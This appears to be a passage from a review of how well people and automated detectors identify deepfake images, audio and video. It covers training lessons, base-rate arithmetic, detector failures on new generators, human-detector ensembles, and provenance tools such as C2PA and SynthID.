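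Whether a lesson helps can depend on what it covers. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned people to a general lesson on all five generators or a shorter one on the generator whose faces they would judge. After the general lesson, the groups judging StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 more often mistook genuine photographs for fakes. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, overall accuracy on single images fell from 88.0% to 81.2% after the general lesson but rose from 89.4% to 97.4% after the specific one. The specific lesson did not significantly reduce accuracy on genuine photographs for any generator.

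Specific lessons also raised accuracy on side-by-side pairs of real and StyleGAN3 images from 66.5% to 89.2%. Being more suspicious of all images cannot explain this gain, because each pair contained exactly one fake. Practice may have contributed, since no group took both tests without a lesson. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Specific lessons are less useful outside an experiment, because people rarely know which generator made an image.

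## What the result implies for risk, and whether automated detectors do better

People's poor scores on detection tests are a common argument for building automated detectors. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, write that people can no longer tell AI-generated media from real media, and that accurate automated detection has therefore become essential. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, cite the review by Diel and colleagues for the same purpose. The full argument has four steps:

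1. People do badly on tests of deepfake detection.
2. These tests predict how people do in everyday life.
3. Fakes that people fail to detect cause harm.
4. Protection therefore has to come from machines.

People do badly on these tests only on average, and it is easy to overstate how badly. Shykula and colleagues showed an estimated 118 student volunteers silent five-second clips of someone speaking, including fakes made by recent video generators. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues call near chance. But the same viewers called only 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so by guessing they would have caught about 24% of the fakes, not 50%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.77, slightly better than Viewer A's. Detection also varied by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 had animated from the first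 frame of a real video, which is no better than guessing.

### Tests and everyday viewing

Deepfakes can be harder to detect in everyday viewing than in a test because nobody has told the viewer to look for them, but they can also be easier to detect because the viewer may know the speaker, the source and the context.

In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) did not tell participants in advance that the study was about deepfakes. They told 2,016 people in the United States that it was about communication styles, showed each of them two ten-second clips, and asked about the speaker's tone, likability and other qualities. They then explained what deepfakes are and asked whether the people in the clips were real. Accuracy was 51%, hardly better than guessing. About half of the 4,032 viewings were of deepfakes, and participants judged 1,429 of these to be real, which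 implies that they identified about 28% of the deepfakes and mistook about 27% of the genuine clips for fakes.

Lovato and colleagues compare this with the 66% accuracy of viewers who knew to look for fakes. That figure comes from *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, a 2022 paper by Groh, Epstein and colleagues that used videos from the same benchmark. The gap suggests that a warning helps, but neither study assigned the warning at random. The warned viewers had come to a website to spot deepfakes, and some of their tests showed videos in pairs, which makes the task easier. The unwarned viewers also had to judge from memory.

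Viewers do much better with speakers they know. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people, mostly on speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In one, 1,006 people judged whether speeches were real or fabricated, and the fabricated ones had computer-generated voices. In another, 200 people saw the same material but were asked only what came to mind, and the researchers counted how many mentioned suspecting a fake.

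| Format | Overall accuracy when asked | Fakes suspected without a prompt | Genuine items suspected without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 74% | 32.4% | 6% |

Transcripts gave people little useful evidence, so knowing what a president is likely to say helped less than seeing and hearing the speech. Viewers who weren't asked whether the videos were fake missed two-thirds of the fakes, but they still suspected fakes about five times as often as genuine videos. A separate group that Groh and colleagues asked directly about the same videos caught 72% of the fakes and doubted 14% of the genuine ones. By the usual formulas, d′, which measures how well viewers told fake from genuine, was about 1.1 without the question and 1.7 with it, while c, which measures their threshold for calling a video fake, was 1.0 without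 it and 0.25 with it. Most of the missed fakes therefore reflect a higher threshold for suspicion, though viewers who weren't asked also seem to have been somewhat worse at telling the videos apart.

Tests also differ from everyday life in that about half of the items are usually fake. Groh and colleagues varied this share between 20% and 80% and found no significant effect on overall accuracy, but even 20% is probably far more than most people encounter.

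These results may not carry over to strangers, whose normal voice and manner the viewer doesn't know. Everyday viewers can also look up where an item came from, which tests rarely allow, but few seem to. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, where members discuss whether pictures and clips are genuine. About 70% of the reasons they gave concerned how an item looked or sounded, and only 4% involved tracing its source.

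### From a missed fake to harm

People who fail to spot a fake may still not believe its message, or may believe it without acting on it. Groh and colleagues summarize several experiments with deepfakes of politicians. A deepfake of Barack Obama left people uncertain more often than it misled them. A deepfake of a Dutch politician was less credible than the real video it was based on, and no more persuasive than the same words as text. Each experiment used very few videos, so a better fake might persuade more people, but the results give little reason to assume that a viewer who misses a political deepfake will change their mind.

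Fraud is different because it can succeed by fooling one person once. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) describe a bank manager in Hong Kong who took a call in 2020 from someone who sounded like a company director he knew. The caller wanted $35 million, and the manager had sent $400,000 before he realized something was wrong. Average detection rates understate this kind of risk. If a fraudster calls 20 employees, and each independently has a 90% chance of spotting the fake, the chance of fooling at least one is 88%.

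Sexual deepfakes humiliate the people in them even when viewers know the images are fake. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites reports of such images spreading through South Korean schools, where the education ministry counted 799 students and 31 teachers as victims. Better detection would help in these cases mainly by getting the images taken down faster.

Too much suspicion is also harmful, because people may reject genuine evidence, and those it incriminates can encourage them to. Members of r/RealOrAI already tend to be too suspicious. Elmas compared their collective verdicts with the known answers for 285 posts. They called 55 of the 166 genuine items AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated ones. Over about a year, the odds that they would misjudge a genuine item rose by about 16% a month. They also seem to have caught more of the AI-generated items over that period, so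 their overall accuracy hardly changed. Members post items to challenge one another, so these error rates are probably higher than for ordinary media, but the trend is consistent with growing suspicion.

### When fakes are rare

False alarms matter most where fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items are fake, that viewers catch 55.54% of the fakes, and that they wrongly call 25% of the genuine items fake. The 25% is an assumption, but it is close to the false alarm rates for video that Shykula and colleagues and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found. Viewers then catch about 56 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 2,475 of the 9,900 genuine items. Only about 2% of the items they call fake are fake:

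56 / (56 + 2,475) ≈ 0.022

A verdict of "fake" roughly doubles the probability that an item is fake, but 98% of the items that viewers flag are real. If half of the items were fake, as in most tests, the same viewers would be right about 69% of the items they flagged.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested one program that correctly classified 97% of fake faces and 97% of real ones. The table shows how this program and others would perform if 1% of items were fake and error rates stayed the same.

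| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers in the example above | 55.54% | 25% | 2% |
| Unprompted viewers of political videos (Groh and colleagues) | 32.4% | 6% | 5% |
| FaceForensics on videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 83% | 86% | 1% |
| Image program on faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 97% | 3% | 25% |

Three out of four faces flagged by the best of these would be genuine. A detector that catches 90% of fakes could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of genuine items if half of the items it flags are to be fake. The assumption that 1% of items are fake is only an illustration. Fakes are presumably much more common among items that somebody has already reported as suspicious, so a detector's flags would more often be correct there.

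### How detectors compare with people

Detectors can be nearly perfect on material like their training data but fail on other material. In a 2023 study of speech deepfakes, Mai and colleagues tested detectors alongside 529 listeners. Detectors trained on the same speakers and speech generator that the listeners heard had an AUC of 1.00. Detectors trained on other recordings had an AUC of 0.25, which means that they usually rated genuine clips as more fake than the fakes. Individual listeners had an AUC of about 0.75, but averaging their ratings of each clip raised it to about 0.95.

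Groups of people had also done about as well as software on video. According to Lovato and colleagues, the 2022 experiments by Groh, Epstein and colleagues found that people were 66% accurate and the winning program from a detection contest was 65% accurate. People who could revise their answers after seeing the program's assessment reached 73%.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that software did much better than people on still images, but people did better on videos. The best image program scored 97% on faces and a second one 79%, while people scored 49%. On videos, people scored 63%, the program FaceForensics 49% and a second program 39%. FaceForensics also often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. It rated 63% of the videos almost certainly fake, though only half of them were.

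Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that software is better at still images and people at videos, but the programs' familiarity with the fakes could explain the results just as well. All the fake faces came from StyleGAN2, and earlier research had shown that the image programs could detect the traces GANs leave. For the videos, the researchers avoided programs trained on the collection the test videos came from, because they wanted to test existing programs on new material.

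Fakes that circulate online are usually new material in this sense. Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Nine open-source detectors had AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on older test sets, but 0.43 to 0.63 on this collection. The researchers then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial detectors.

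| Medium | Best open-source AUC, as released | Best open-source AUC, retrained | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would be at least 90% accurate. They base this on how often the people who labeled the collection agreed with one another, which does not measure accuracy, and the labelers could search for an item's original source. The audio scores probably overstate how accurate the commercial detectors are, because when the labelers could not trace a recording, they counted it as fake only if at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

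Newer video generators have caused the same problem again. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of 0.70, down from 0.90 on an earlier benchmark, and several were close to 0.5. The human viewers' d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, so they did about as well as the best detector. Retraining that detector on clips from a single open-source generator raised its AUC to at least 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators, but left it at about 0.70 for the fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from a different open-source generator made it slightly worse on average. Software can therefore detect many of the newest fakes, but its developers have to keep updating it and cannot be sure which updates will help. Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, said in July 2026 that deepfakes now evade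 some of them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

On average, people also did better than detectors in the broadest recent comparison. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 200 people and 95 detectors. On a standard benchmark of YouTube videos showing people facing the camera, the average person scored 74.3% and the average detector 61.0%. On phone videos of people doing everyday things at home, the scores were 78.4% and 53.7%. Anyone choosing a detector would want the best one, and detectors varied so much on the YouTube videos that some probably beat the average person. On the home videos, nearly all of them scored close to 50%.

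### Detectors, people and records of origin

Combining people with software can help because they make different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues found that people's errors were mostly missed fakes, while detectors' errors were mostly genuine videos flagged as fake. Shykula and colleagues found that three detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the LTX 2.3 clips that viewers could not tell from real ones. On Grok Imagine clips, which viewers found easiest to identify as fake, no detector had an AUC above 0.67.

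Combining people with detectors helps only if the detectors are good enough. Postiglione and colleagues pooled the ratings of about six people per video, pooled the detectors' scores, and then averaged the two. On the YouTube videos, the combination was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the pooled people and 86.9% for the pooled detectors. On the home videos, the pooled detectors were right only 60.7% of the time, and adding them to the people changed accuracy from 92.8% to 92.4%. The combination made no highly confident errors on either set, partly because the average of two scores can be badly wrong only if neither score is clearly right.

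Pooling people's judgments also has limits. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, had ten people judge each of 96 videos. They rarely doubted genuine videos but missed many manipulated ones, and no way of combining their votes could identify the fakes that most of them had missed. Averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. A detector can catch some of the errors people share, but Soprano and colleagues note that in the 2022 experiments by Groh, Epstein and colleagues, the detector's wrong assessments pushed some people towards wrong answers. Given the base rates, a detector's flag is better treated as a reason to check an item than as proof that it is fake.

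One way to check an item is to look for a record of its origin. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed history to a file, and Google's SynthID embeds an imperceptible signal in media when an AI system generates it. Elmas points out that these systems only work if widely adopted, and that social media platforms often strip the attached records. Research that Elmas cites also found that attackers who know how a hidden signal works can remove or forge it in more than 80% of attempts. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that an item is real or that it is fake. A valid signed history is more useful because it can help prevent genuine footage from being mistaken for a fake, though it does not show that what the footage depicts is true.

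Some protections work even if neither people nor software can detect a deepfake. For example, an employee who gets an urgent call asking for money can hang up and call the supposed speaker back on a known number.
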